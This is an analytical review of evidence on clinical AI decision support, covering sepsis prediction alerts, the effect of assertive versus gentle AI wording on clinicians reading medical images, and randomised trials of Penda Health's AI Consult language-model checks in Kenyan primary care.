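Unlike a drug warning, which concerns an existing order, a deterioration alert predicts that a patient is about to get worse. Few patients deteriorate at any given time, so false alarms are common. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of such alerts, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects, such as extra work and interruptions. In some hospitals, nursing staff disabled the alarms.

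The most studied of these alerts concern sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. Prompt antibiotics can save the patient's life. Epic, an electronic health records company, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers found that it performed poorly. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites an earlier study of admitted patients in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%) and about seven in eight of its alerts were false (a positive predictive value of 12%).

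*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools results from more than 900,000 patients to assess Epic's sepsis model. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing at random would score 0.5.

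The model also used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, so it could raise an alert because a doctor had already started treatment. Such an alert is correct but useless, so dismissing it does no harm. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Most alerts are still false. The model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and staff would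 have to assess 24 to 69 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within four hours. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

Johns Hopkins University developed a competing system called TREWS. The version described in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* waited for a sign of organ damage before it raised an alert, as clinicians had requested. Across five hospitals, it caught 82% of sepsis cases. Staff entered an assessment for 89% of its alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they assessed. These numbers are much better than Epic's, but the comparison is loose because clinicians themselves judged which TREWS alerts were correct.

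Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that mortality among patients with sepsis was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours than when nobody assessed it in that time. This does not prove that the alert saved lives, because every patient in the comparison had one and the groups differed in how quickly staff responded. As Freethink notes, a slow response may mean that the team was small or overwhelmed, which could endanger a patient with or without an alert. Staff may also respond faster to typical cases, which are easier to recognise and treat. The researchers adjusted for many such differences, but they could adjust only for what was in the records. Even if fast confirmation does save lives, some of those clinicians would have spotted the sepsis just as quickly without the alert.

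Comparing death rates before and after a hospital introduces an alert avoids this problem, but death rates may already be falling. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combines 18 studies and finds a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, which uses the records of 718,000 patients in England's National Health Service, shows why such figures need caution. Mortality fell at all three hospital groups that introduced sepsis screening, but the fall was significant at only two after the researchers allowed for existing trends.

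Randomisation deals with both problems. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* sets out the design of the SCREEN trial, in which software generated alerts on 45 wards but staff saw them only from a randomly assigned date. An overwhelmed team might answer alerts late, but it could not influence when its ward started seeing them. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a single-centre randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of arrival with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. Because the alert was assigned at random, that trial is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment.

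## Does a confident tone help clinicians read medical images?

A program that finds a lump on a scan might call it cancer or suggest a second look. The best-known studies of this choice come from Francisco Maria Calisto and colleagues in Lisbon, who work on breast imaging. They conclude that less experienced clinicians benefit from firm wording and that experts prefer gentler wording. But their experiments changed more than the wording, which weakens the case for a confident tone.

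### Rating breast images

Radiologists rate breast images on a scale called BI-RADS. A rating of 1 means nothing abnormal, and 2 means a harmless finding. A 3 is probably harmless and usually leads to another scan some months later. A 4 is suspicious and usually leads to a biopsy, and a 5 is very likely cancer. A one-point error can matter a lot, because the difference between 3 and 4 often decides whether the patient has a biopsy now or waits. Calisto (2020) described an early interface for this work, which combined several types of image with BI-RADS ratings and outlines of the lesions.

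The group first tested whether AI advice helped at all. *BreastScreening-AI* (Calisto, Santiago and Nunes, 2022) compared 45 clinicians' work with and without an AI model's opinion. Clinicians took three minutes less per patient with the AI's opinion, and 91% responded favourably to the design. These results don't show whether tone matters, because the study didn't compare different wordings of the advice.

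*Assertiveness-based Agent Communication for a Personalized Medicine on Medical Imaging Diagnosis* (2023) examined this question with 52 clinicians. According to Calisto's summary, *Personalized AI for Medical Diagnosis* (2023), the study compared a conventional AI agent with one that adapted its tone and explanations to the clinician's level of experience. In an invented example, a suggestive message about a lump might read "These findings may fit BI-RADS 4; consider a biopsy," and an assertive one "This is BI-RADS 4. Order a biopsy."

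Clinicians made faster and more accurate diagnoses with the adapted agent, and novices improved the most. Clinicians also rated it as more trustworthy and reliable. The summary doesn't give the size of these effects, so accuracy may have risen by one correct rating in a hundred or by ten, which would matter much more.

The pattern is plausible because a novice hesitating between a 3 and a 4 may need a clear answer to start from, while a radiologist who has read thousands of scans may resent an instruction from software. In *Personalized explanations for clinician-AI interaction in breast imaging diagnosis*, Calisto, Abrantes and colleagues (2025) also pursued the idea of adapting communication to expertise.

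### Tone, explanation or a better fit

The adapted agent differed from the conventional one in at least two ways, because it matched both its tone and its explanations to the user. If novices made fewer errors with it, the cause may have been the firm wording, the explanations pitched at their level, or both. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give clinicians of the same experience identical findings and explanations and vary only the firmness of the wording. To test whether matching the tone to the user helps, they would also have to give some novices the gentle version and some experts the firm one.

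Fifty-two clinicians is a respectable sample for this kind of experiment, but dividing them by experience leaves small groups. Two equal groups would have 26 people each, and finer divisions would leave fewer. Having each clinician rate many images helps, but it doesn't replace having more clinicians, because one person's ratings all reflect the same habits and training.

The result also depends on how often the agent was wrong. If its advice was nearly always right, novices could have become more accurate just by following it, without getting better at reading images themselves. To check for learning, researchers would have to test the novices again later without the agent.

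Another experiment shows that clinicians can choose the right next step without classifying the image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents assessed breast images alongside simulated AI advice. When the advice was right and the patient had cancer, early-stage residents chose the right next step in 92% of cases but gave the right BI-RADS category in only 44%. Part of that gap is harmless, since several categories can lead to the same next step. But scoring only the decision would have made these residents look much more skilled than they were.

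### Other evidence on tone

Outside medicine, an AI system's tone can change people's decisions. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) describes experiments in which an AI system, acting as an assistant, a second-opinion provider or an expert, explained its suggestions in different tones, such as formal or humorous. When the system gave a second opinion, tone significantly influenced people's decisions regardless of their personal characteristics. In other circumstances, the effect depended on who the user was.

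Image-reading software often serves as a second opinion, so this result is a reason to take its wording seriously. It doesn't justify preferring confident wording, because a tone that changes decisions can make them worse. Jokes and firm instructions also differ from neutral sentences in very different ways.

There is little direct evidence from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses the concern that fluent, confident language makes clinicians more likely to follow bad advice, but none of the studies it identified had tested this. The gap matters more now that language models, which usually sound confident, write some of the advice.

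*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Cai and colleagues that pathologists needed to understand an AI system's "medical personality" before they could treat it as a colleague. A doctor learns over time that one colleague often calls findings suspicious and another rarely does, and adjusts for it. Software that changes its tone to suit the listener could make that adjustment harder.

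### When firmness pays

There is a simple argument for matching the system's tone to the clinician's experience. Firm wording matters only when the clinician and the system disagree. If it makes clinicians switch to the system's answer more often, whether or not that answer is right, it helps when the system is right in most disagreements and does harm when the clinician is.

Suppose a novice and the system disagree on 100 images, and one of them is right each time. The system is right on 80. The novice switches to the system's answer half the time when the wording is gentle, which gives 50 correct answers, and 70% of the time when it is firm, which gives 62. An expert has better reasons to disagree, so suppose the system is right on only 40 of the expert's 100 disagreements. If the expert switches at the same rates, firm wording reduces the number of correct answers from 50 to 46.

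If the system is right in a share *q* of disagreements and firm wording raises the switching rate by *d*, the share of correct answers changes by *d* × (2*q* − 1), which is positive when *q* is above one half. The formula assumes that firm wording is equally persuasive whether the advice is right or wrong. If experts can recognize bad advice however firmly it is worded, firm wording leads them into fewer errors.

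In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made a diagnosis from ear images, saw an AI model's recommendation and then gave a final answer. They made 1,300 assessments and initially disagreed with the model in 499 of them. They accepted its recommendation in 395 of those cases, and 379 of the resulting diagnoses were correct. The model was therefore right in at least 76% of the disagreements.

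| | Disagreements with the AI model | Accepted its advice | Correct final diagnosis when they rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otology professors | 76 | 66% | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents | 187 | 84% | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents | 236 | 80% | 8 of 48 |

Junior residents who rejected the advice were usually wrong, which fits the idea that novices have the most to gain from a firmer system. But the professors were also wrong in 15 of the 26 cases where they rejected it. Unless the model was also wrong in most of those 15, firmer advice might have helped them too. With a system this accurate, gentler advice would not improve experts' diagnoses, so the only reason to use it would be that experts tolerate it better. In a hospital where the same model performed worse, gentler advice could lead to better diagnoses.

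### Is experience the right guide?

Matching tone to experience works only if experience predicts how a clinician will use advice, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) tested 28 clinicians on breast cancer diagnosis and found that neither their performance nor the trust shown in their behaviour depended on experience. In a mammography pilot, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, diagnostic errors also did not differ significantly by experience. However, both studies were small enough to miss a moderate difference. In the simulated breast-imaging experiment, early-stage residents were much easier to mislead than advanced ones.

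That last result is a problem for assertive wording, because the people who would get the firmest messages are the least able to recognise a bad one.

Seniority is also only a rough measure of skill. A radiologist with twenty years of experience in mammography may be nearly a novice at reading breast MRI. A better design would probably vary the tone with the strength of the evidence in each case rather than with the reader's seniority. If the system is firm with a junior doctor about every image, the doctor can't use its tone to judge which images are clear-cut. A firm message is useful to readers at any level if the system uses one only when it is very likely to be right, which requires sound estimates of its own accuracy.

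### A copilot for kidney specialists and obstetricians

Zhu and colleagues studied junior and senior clinicians using AICare, a system that leaves much more to their judgment. It works with patient records instead of images. It plots the patient's risk over time, lists the test results that contributed most to that risk, and compares the patient with others. A language model adds a short written recommendation, which the interface labels as preliminary and in need of checking.

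Sixteen people, including doctors, nurses and students, took part at three hospital sites in China. Thirteen were from nephrology (kidney medicine) and three from obstetrics. The nephrology group estimated whether dialysis patients would die within a year, and the obstetrics group estimated the risk of premature birth in women carrying more than one baby. Each participant assessed ten real, anonymised cases, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same records. Roughly half used AICare first. The researchers deliberately included cases that the model got wrong, and warned participants that it could make mistakes.

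Participants reported a lower mental workload with AICare and more confidence in their answers, and both differences were statistically significant. Their accuracy did not clearly change. Among the eight participants whose accuracy the researchers compared, it was 72.5% with AICare and 62.5% without, a difference of four answers out of 40. A study this small could easily miss a real improvement. It also can't rule out that AICare makes people more confident without making them more accurate, which would be undesirable.

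The results by seniority run against Calisto's finding that novices gained most:

| | With AICare | Without AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, seniors (5 people) | 80% | 56% |
| Accuracy, juniors (3 people) | 60% | 73% |
| Time per case, seniors (9 people) | 132 seconds | 114 seconds |
| Time per case, juniors (3 people) | 75 seconds | 111 seconds |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The juniors' apparent decline is only two answers out of 15, so it is no reason to think that AICare harms them. The results also give little support to the idea that juniors benefit most.

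Screen recordings showed a clearer contrast in how people worked. Seniors inspected individual points on the risk curve an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for juniors, and moved between the patient's history and current results about four times as often. Zhu and colleagues call the seniors' behaviour "adversarial verification", meaning that the seniors tested the model's reasoning against the data. In their view, juniors used the system as a "cognitive scaffold", a ready-made structure for their own analysis.

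The second description may be too generous. Someone who spends a third less time on a case and checks less of the data could be using a scaffold or simply accepting the answer, and counts of mouse movements cannot distinguish the two. But the model was right in eight of the ten cases used to compare accuracy, so juniors who copied it every time should have scored about 80%. The juniors actually scored 60%, so they probably were not just copying.

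In interviews, clinicians talked more about whether the advice was specific and made medical sense than about how firm it was. One obstetrician called the written recommendation a "quick consult note". Another thought it fitted poorly with practice and wanted explicit risks at particular points in pregnancy, such as 28 or 34 weeks. A chief physician in nephrology dismissed the text as "boilerplate". A more confident tone would not have addressed these complaints. Seeing the model's reasoning increased clinicians' trust when the reasoning was plausible, but made them reject the advice faster when it contradicted established medicine.

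The labels "junior" and "senior" also need care. Zhu and colleagues define juniors as people with five years of experience or less, and their comparisons of accuracy, time and checking all appear to use the same three juniors from one regional hospital. But only one of the eight participants there, a resident doctor, had so little experience. The other two juniors were most likely the nurses, who each had 11 to 15 years. If so, the difference in checking may be largely between doctors and nurses, and would be a poor basis for deciding what tone to use in software for new doctors.

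## What changed when a language model checked every visit in Kenyan clinics?

Each of AICare's sixteen users worked through ten archived cases. In early 2025 Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, held a much larger trial of a language model tool called AI Consult. The tool checked about 20,000 ordinary visits while clinicians were still writing them up. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared those visits with a similar number in which clinicians worked without the tool. Physicians who later read the notes found fewer errors in the visits with AI Consult, but much of the benefit appeared only after managers began coaching clinicians to act on its warnings.

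### Version 1: a button

Penda's 16 clinics are open day and night and together handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, a licensed clinician with a three-year diploma and a year of supervised practice. A clinical officer may treat a feverish infant and an adult with chest pain in the same hour.

From 2019 Penda used written rules that reminded clinicians how to manage some common conditions. Adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, although other quality programmes ran at the same time. But the rules covered only conditions someone had written them for. Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, told Park (2025) in *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics* that his team had to write separate guides for uncomplicated malaria, malaria in adults, low platelet counts and so on.

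A language model could cover all of these at once. Version 1 of AI Consult, released in February 2024, added a button to the medical record. Clinicians could press it to request a short or long summary of advice, or a treatment plan, and the model wrote an answer based on the notes so far.

Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) studied the button's first eight months in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. They used records of 258,106 visits, along with interviews and group discussions with 42 staff. Use of the button rose from 4% of visits to 47%. Korom and colleagues reported about 60%, perhaps for a later date.

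Clinicians rated 31% of the answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. They preferred short answers, and by September they used only the summary in 58% of visits with AI Consult and only the long version in 9%. Thirteen people said the tool saved time because they no longer walked to another room to ask a colleague, while nine thought it lengthened visits. Some complained of slow internet connections and AI Consult's poor local knowledge. It sometimes recommended medicines not available in Kenya, and it misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

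The larger problem was that clinicians tended to skip the button when a case looked familiar. This is sensible if they are right about which cases are easy, but a wrongly confident clinician will not ask for help. Obong'o and colleagues concluded that developers should look for alternatives to relying on clinicians to ask. They did not measure how many errors occurred in visits where nobody pressed the button, so the effect of skipping it is unknown.

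Clinicians also often pressed the button without acting on the advice. In Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations that used the long version. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. The panel judged 7.8% of the answers to contain harmful advice, but Penda's own earlier audit of 100 cases had found none. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding no harmful answers in 100 cases would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for harm, and Penda's looks too lenient.

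### Version 2: an automatic check

Version 2, introduced in January 2025, needs no button. It runs whenever a clinician finishes typing in one of five fields (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves to another. The record system then sends everything written so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI. The instructions sent with it describe Penda's clinics, summarise the relevant guidelines and give examples of good answers. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action:

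- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or leave alone.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing.

A red response is a soft stop, since the clinician can acknowledge it and keep the original plan. If the clinician changes something instead, the check runs again and may return a different colour.

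In one published example, a two-year-old had been vomiting, and a blood test showed anaemia. The clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis and did not mention the anaemia. A red alert flagged the omission, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. The alert did not flag the tonsillitis diagnosis, although a rapid test for streptococcus, the usual bacterial cause, was negative. In another example, a red alert led a clinician to cancel metronidazole, an antibiotic, for a toddler with simple diarrhoea.

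### Tuning the interruptions

GPT-4o returned about 155,000 responses in roughly 20,600 visits during the study, or seven to eight per visit. Clinicians would not have tolerated the tool if every response had interrupted them, so Penda put much of its work into setting the timing and thresholds for interruptions.

Penda first ran the check only when the patient was about to leave the room for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and changing it in front of the patient was awkward. Running the check whenever the clinician left a field in the notes solved this problem, but acknowledging a red alert also counted as leaving a field. That triggered another check on half-written notes, and often another red alert. Engineers changed the trigger to stop this.

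The thresholds depended mostly on the examples in the instructions. Penda had the tool give a red alert when vital signs such as temperature or pulse were missing, because a clinician can hardly choose tests without them. Penda also wanted fuller patient histories, but early versions gave so many red alerts about missing details that it settled for a looser standard. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool at first gave alerts when a child's blood pressure was missing, though Penda doesn't routinely measure it in children.

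The yellow bell and green tick came later. An early design showed only red pop-ups, so it could not raise a moderate concern without interrupting the clinician. When nothing appeared, clinicians also had to wait in case an alert was still coming.

Slow responses became a problem only in real clinics. As more clinicians used the tool at once, responses slowed until the advice arrived too late to be useful. Penda rewrote the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. It also valued speed over the better performance of reasoning models, which take longer because they work through a problem before answering.

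### The comparison

The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 in 15 clinics. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each clinic to have access to AI Consult. After some clinicians left, 57 had access and 49 did not. For those without access, the model ran in "shadow mode", meaning the software logged each colour without showing it to anyone.

Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but their two groups add up to 39,579. The paper probably misprints the size of the AI group, which is 20,589 there and 20,859 in OpenAI's summary. The difference is too small to affect the results.

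A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. They saw the notes, test results, diagnosis and treatment, but did not know which clinicians had used AI Consult or that the study was about it. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover visits from 1 March, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool.

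| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error averted | Reduction in percentage points | Approximate error rate without and with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 | 8.8 | 28% and 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 | 3.6 | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 | 5.5 | 35% and 29% |
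| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 | 7.2 | 57% and 49% |

Averting one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits means 5.5 fewer errors per 100 visits. The error rates in the last column are calculated from the other figures. Despite the relative reductions, the physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI Consult. Many of these would have been minor, since prescribing an antibiotic with an unnecessarily broad range was enough for a score of 2.

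Each clinician contributed hundreds of visits, and visits to the same clinician tend to resemble each other. When Korom and colleagues adjusted for this and for differences between clinics and patients, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors barely changed. The reduction in history-taking errors fell to 25.3%, and the reduction in testing errors was no longer statistically significant.

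Korom and colleagues also estimate that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000. Both estimates are probably too high, because the researchers multiplied the effect by 400,000 annual visits, about the total for visits of every kind. A third of Penda's visits during the study were of types they had excluded, such as dental appointments and requests for over-the-counter medicines. Without those, the estimates would be nearer 15,000 and 19,000.

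### How far to trust the ratings

Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and they often disagreed about whether there was an error. Their kappa, a measure of agreement, was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the physicians didn't know who had used the tool, this disagreement should not favour either group, and it would tend to make a real difference look smaller. The absolute error rates are much less certain than the difference between the groups, because a stricter or more lenient panel could have changed them substantially.

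OpenAI had an interest in the result. It made the model, paid for the study, selected the physicians, advised on the tool's further development and took part in the analysis and writing. Of the 18 authors, 17 worked for OpenAI or Penda. The physicians didn't know which group each visit came from, which protects against the most obvious bias. The researchers also published their analysis code, but withheld the patient data for privacy reasons. They still made many choices about what to measure and how to describe it, so it matters that other researchers test the tool too.

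A more basic limit is that the physicians judged only written records. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their median note was about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. The largest reduction was in history and examination errors, where fuller notes would help most. After a few alerts, a clinician would look better by starting to record chest examinations they had always done, with no change in the patient's care, or by typing "chest clear" without listening, just to stop the alerts.

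Some of the improvement must be real, though, because the physicians also found fewer wrong medicines, and a clinician can't fix a wrong prescription by writing longer notes. A prompt can also lead a clinician to do an examination they would not otherwise have done. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard an abnormal sound in an infant's heart and credited AI Consult with helping her catch it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

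The detailed ratings are uneven:

| Problem found by the physicians | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Key details missing from the history | 69.1% | 58.9% |
| Main diagnosis probably wrong | 26.5% | 23.2% |
| Relevant additional diagnosis missing | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| Unjustified tests ordered | 13.9% | 15.8% |

The third row is surprising because the anaemia that the alert caught in the two-year-old was this kind of omission. Such catches evidently happened, but not often enough to change the overall rate. The increase in unjustified tests could be due to chance, but it is worth watching in a tool that often flags omissions.

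### Why coaching mattered

During the first month, AI Consult made little clear difference to diagnosis or treatment. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits where the last check in at least one category was still red. This rate started at 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the red alerts were resolving hardly more of the problems than clinicians who couldn't.

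A high rate could mean that clinicians didn't see the alerts, didn't read them, or read them and disagreed. Clinicians missed some alerts because responses were slow. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicines, so any warning came too late. According to OpenAI, others didn't realise that red alerts were important.

From 1 March, Penda worked on each of these. Respected colleagues in every clinic showed others how they used the tool, and managers went through real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Coaches asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Penda also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how they ranked among their peers, which surprised many of them, and publicly recognised those who did well.

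The left-in-red rate fell to about 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The reductions in errors also grew, except for choice of tests:

| Type of error | Relative reduction in the first month | Relative reduction from 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

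Coaching is a likely reason for the growth, but the study can't isolate its effect. Penda was also fixing the slow responses and improving the instructions during the first month, and clinicians were gaining experience. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, so chance may account for part of the change. Penda also didn't give the control group its shadow-mode scores or coach it on them, so the main results describe AI Consult combined with a management campaign. A clinic that installs only the software should expect a smaller effect.

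Clinicians judged by the colour of an alert may also learn to satisfy the software instead of treating patients better. It is somewhat reassuring that the physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the final diagnosis check was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%. For tests, however, the colour was not clearly related to the physicians' ratings, which may be why AI Consult helped least there.

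Even when the final treatment check was green, the physicians found an error in one visit in three.

Coaching did not work equally well for every clinician. By the end, the best tenth left almost no visits in red. Those with the highest rates of visits left in red improved early on but then lost some of that progress. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had stopped paying attention.

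### Fewer first alerts

Clinicians with AI Consult also began to get fewer red alerts on the first check. The share of visits in which the first check in any category was red (the "started red" rate) fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while in the control group it stayed between 45% and 50%. This rate reflects what clinicians wrote before getting any advice on that part of the visit.

An early alert about the history could improve the later diagnosis and treatment sections even if the clinician had learned nothing. Korom and colleagues therefore looked at the history checks alone, where this could not happen, and found a similar fall. OpenAI's Karan Singhal, who led the study, told Park that the educational effect was a bit of a surprise because the team had not set out to study it.

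It is less certain whether the clinicians became better at medicine or better at predicting what would trigger an alert, such as an incomplete set of vital signs. Probably both happened, and the two overlap, since recording vital signs is good practice. Nobody tested these clinicians without the tool afterwards, so the fall in first alerts does not rule out deskilling.

More than half of the final gap in left-in-red rates may have come from clinicians learning to avoid problems, and the rest from clinicians correcting problems after an alert. By the end, the groups differed by 10 to 15 percentage points in the share of visits that started red and by about 20 points in the share that finished red. The estimate is rough because a visit can start green and turn red later.

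### Longer visits

The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, an increase of about a quarter. Visits with few checks took a similar time in both groups, but the gap widened as the number of checks grew, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra minutes responding to the advice.

For a clinician who sees 20 patients in a shift, 3.4 extra minutes per visit adds up to more than an hour. Clinicians spend about one extra hour for each diagnostic error averted, though that hour also prevents some treatment errors. This may be a good use of time in a quiet clinic, but in a crowded one, patients would wait longer and some might leave without being seen.

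The extra time may depend on how hard managers press clinicians to respond. A later randomised trial at Penda added no incentives to use the tool, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

Clinicians seemed to think the tool was worth using. In an anonymous survey, all 36 respondents with AI Consult said it improved their care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. Another 21 clinicians with access did not reply, and they may have been less enthusiastic. Some respondents also had complaints. One kept getting red alerts for prescribing injections, although they had recorded that the patient vomited everything taken by mouth. Another said the treatment advice kept changing, which is to be expected when the check reruns each time the notes change. A third wrote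 that the tool improves quality "but also can mislead".

### Twelve safety reports and two deaths

Penda's staff can file a report whenever they think care has harmed a patient or nearly done so. They filed twelve during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five in the control group. Penda's reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. In six of the twelve reports, they thought following its warnings might have prevented or reduced the harm.

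Two of the twelve patients died. One was a young adult in the control group with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The model, running in shadow mode, had returned several red alerts recommending a closer look at the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. The other was an infant in the AI group with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The model returned red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing again and giving oxygen. This happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

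The alerts for both patients do seem to have been about the right organs. But nearly half of all visits started with a red alert at that time, so finding one in the record of a patient who later died is weak evidence by itself that the software would have saved them. Clinicians would also have had to recognise that these alerts were different from the many others they saw.

In three other reports from the AI group, AI Consult missed the clinician's error. One clinician misdiagnosed a child with a stomach ulcer, another prescribed a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and a third overlooked a positive test for *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach infection.

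Twelve reports are too few to compare the safety of the two groups. Staff also file them only when they notice something has gone wrong, so there would be no report on a patient who followed bad advice, got worse at home and never came back.

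## Do fewer recorded errors mean healthier patients?

The physicians who found fewer errors with AI Consult reviewed only the clinicians' notes. A later randomised trial in the same Kenyan clinics followed patients for two weeks and found no clear difference in how they fared. In a later Nigerian study, physicians who had examined the patients themselves saw little improvement when health workers revised their plans with a language model's advice. A small benefit to patients is still possible, but no study has demonstrated it.

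### Two weeks after the visit

The Kenyan trial, by Agweyu and colleagues, ran from 22 April to 16 July 2025 in Penda's 16 clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult's automatic checks and 51 to work without them, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. They excluded patients who needed emergency treatment on arrival, whom a mistake might have harmed most.

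Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A case counted as a treatment failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two Kenyan family physicians, who also didn't know which clinicians had the tool, independently judged each reported event.

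Phoning patients is a better test than reading their notes, because a patient who is still ill can say so whatever the clinician wrote down. But a missed diagnosis that caused no trouble within two weeks would probably not have come up on the phone.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but this difference could be due to chance. The US broadcaster NPR reported the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is easy to misread because there were slightly more failures with the tool than without it.

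### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The two groups of patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. The researchers randomised clinicians, apparently without balancing the groups within each clinic, and some clinicians saw far more patients than others. Four of the clinics show how lopsided the result was:

| Clinic | Patients with AI Consult | Patients without |
|---|---|---|
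| Zimmerman | 1,088 | 401 |
| Kawangware | 329 | 24 |
| Umoja 1 | 310 | 723 |
| Pipeline | 90 | 585 |

If patients at Zimmerman were sicker than those at Pipeline, the AI group would have more failures even if the tool did some good. An invented example with two clinics makes this easier to see:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
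| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because three-quarters of its patients come from the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic avoids it by comparing patients within the same clinic and then combining the comparisons.

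The adjusted figure deserves more weight than the raw one because it was the trial's main analysis and allows for differences between clinicians, so one busy officer with an unusually high failure rate affects it less. But it depends on a statistical model, and a clinic like Kawangware, with only 24 patients in the control group, provides very little data for comparison.

Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This agreement adds only limited support, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, which was itself favourable. A clinic with few failures would tend to get a favourable estimate almost regardless of its own data.

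### What the trial rules out

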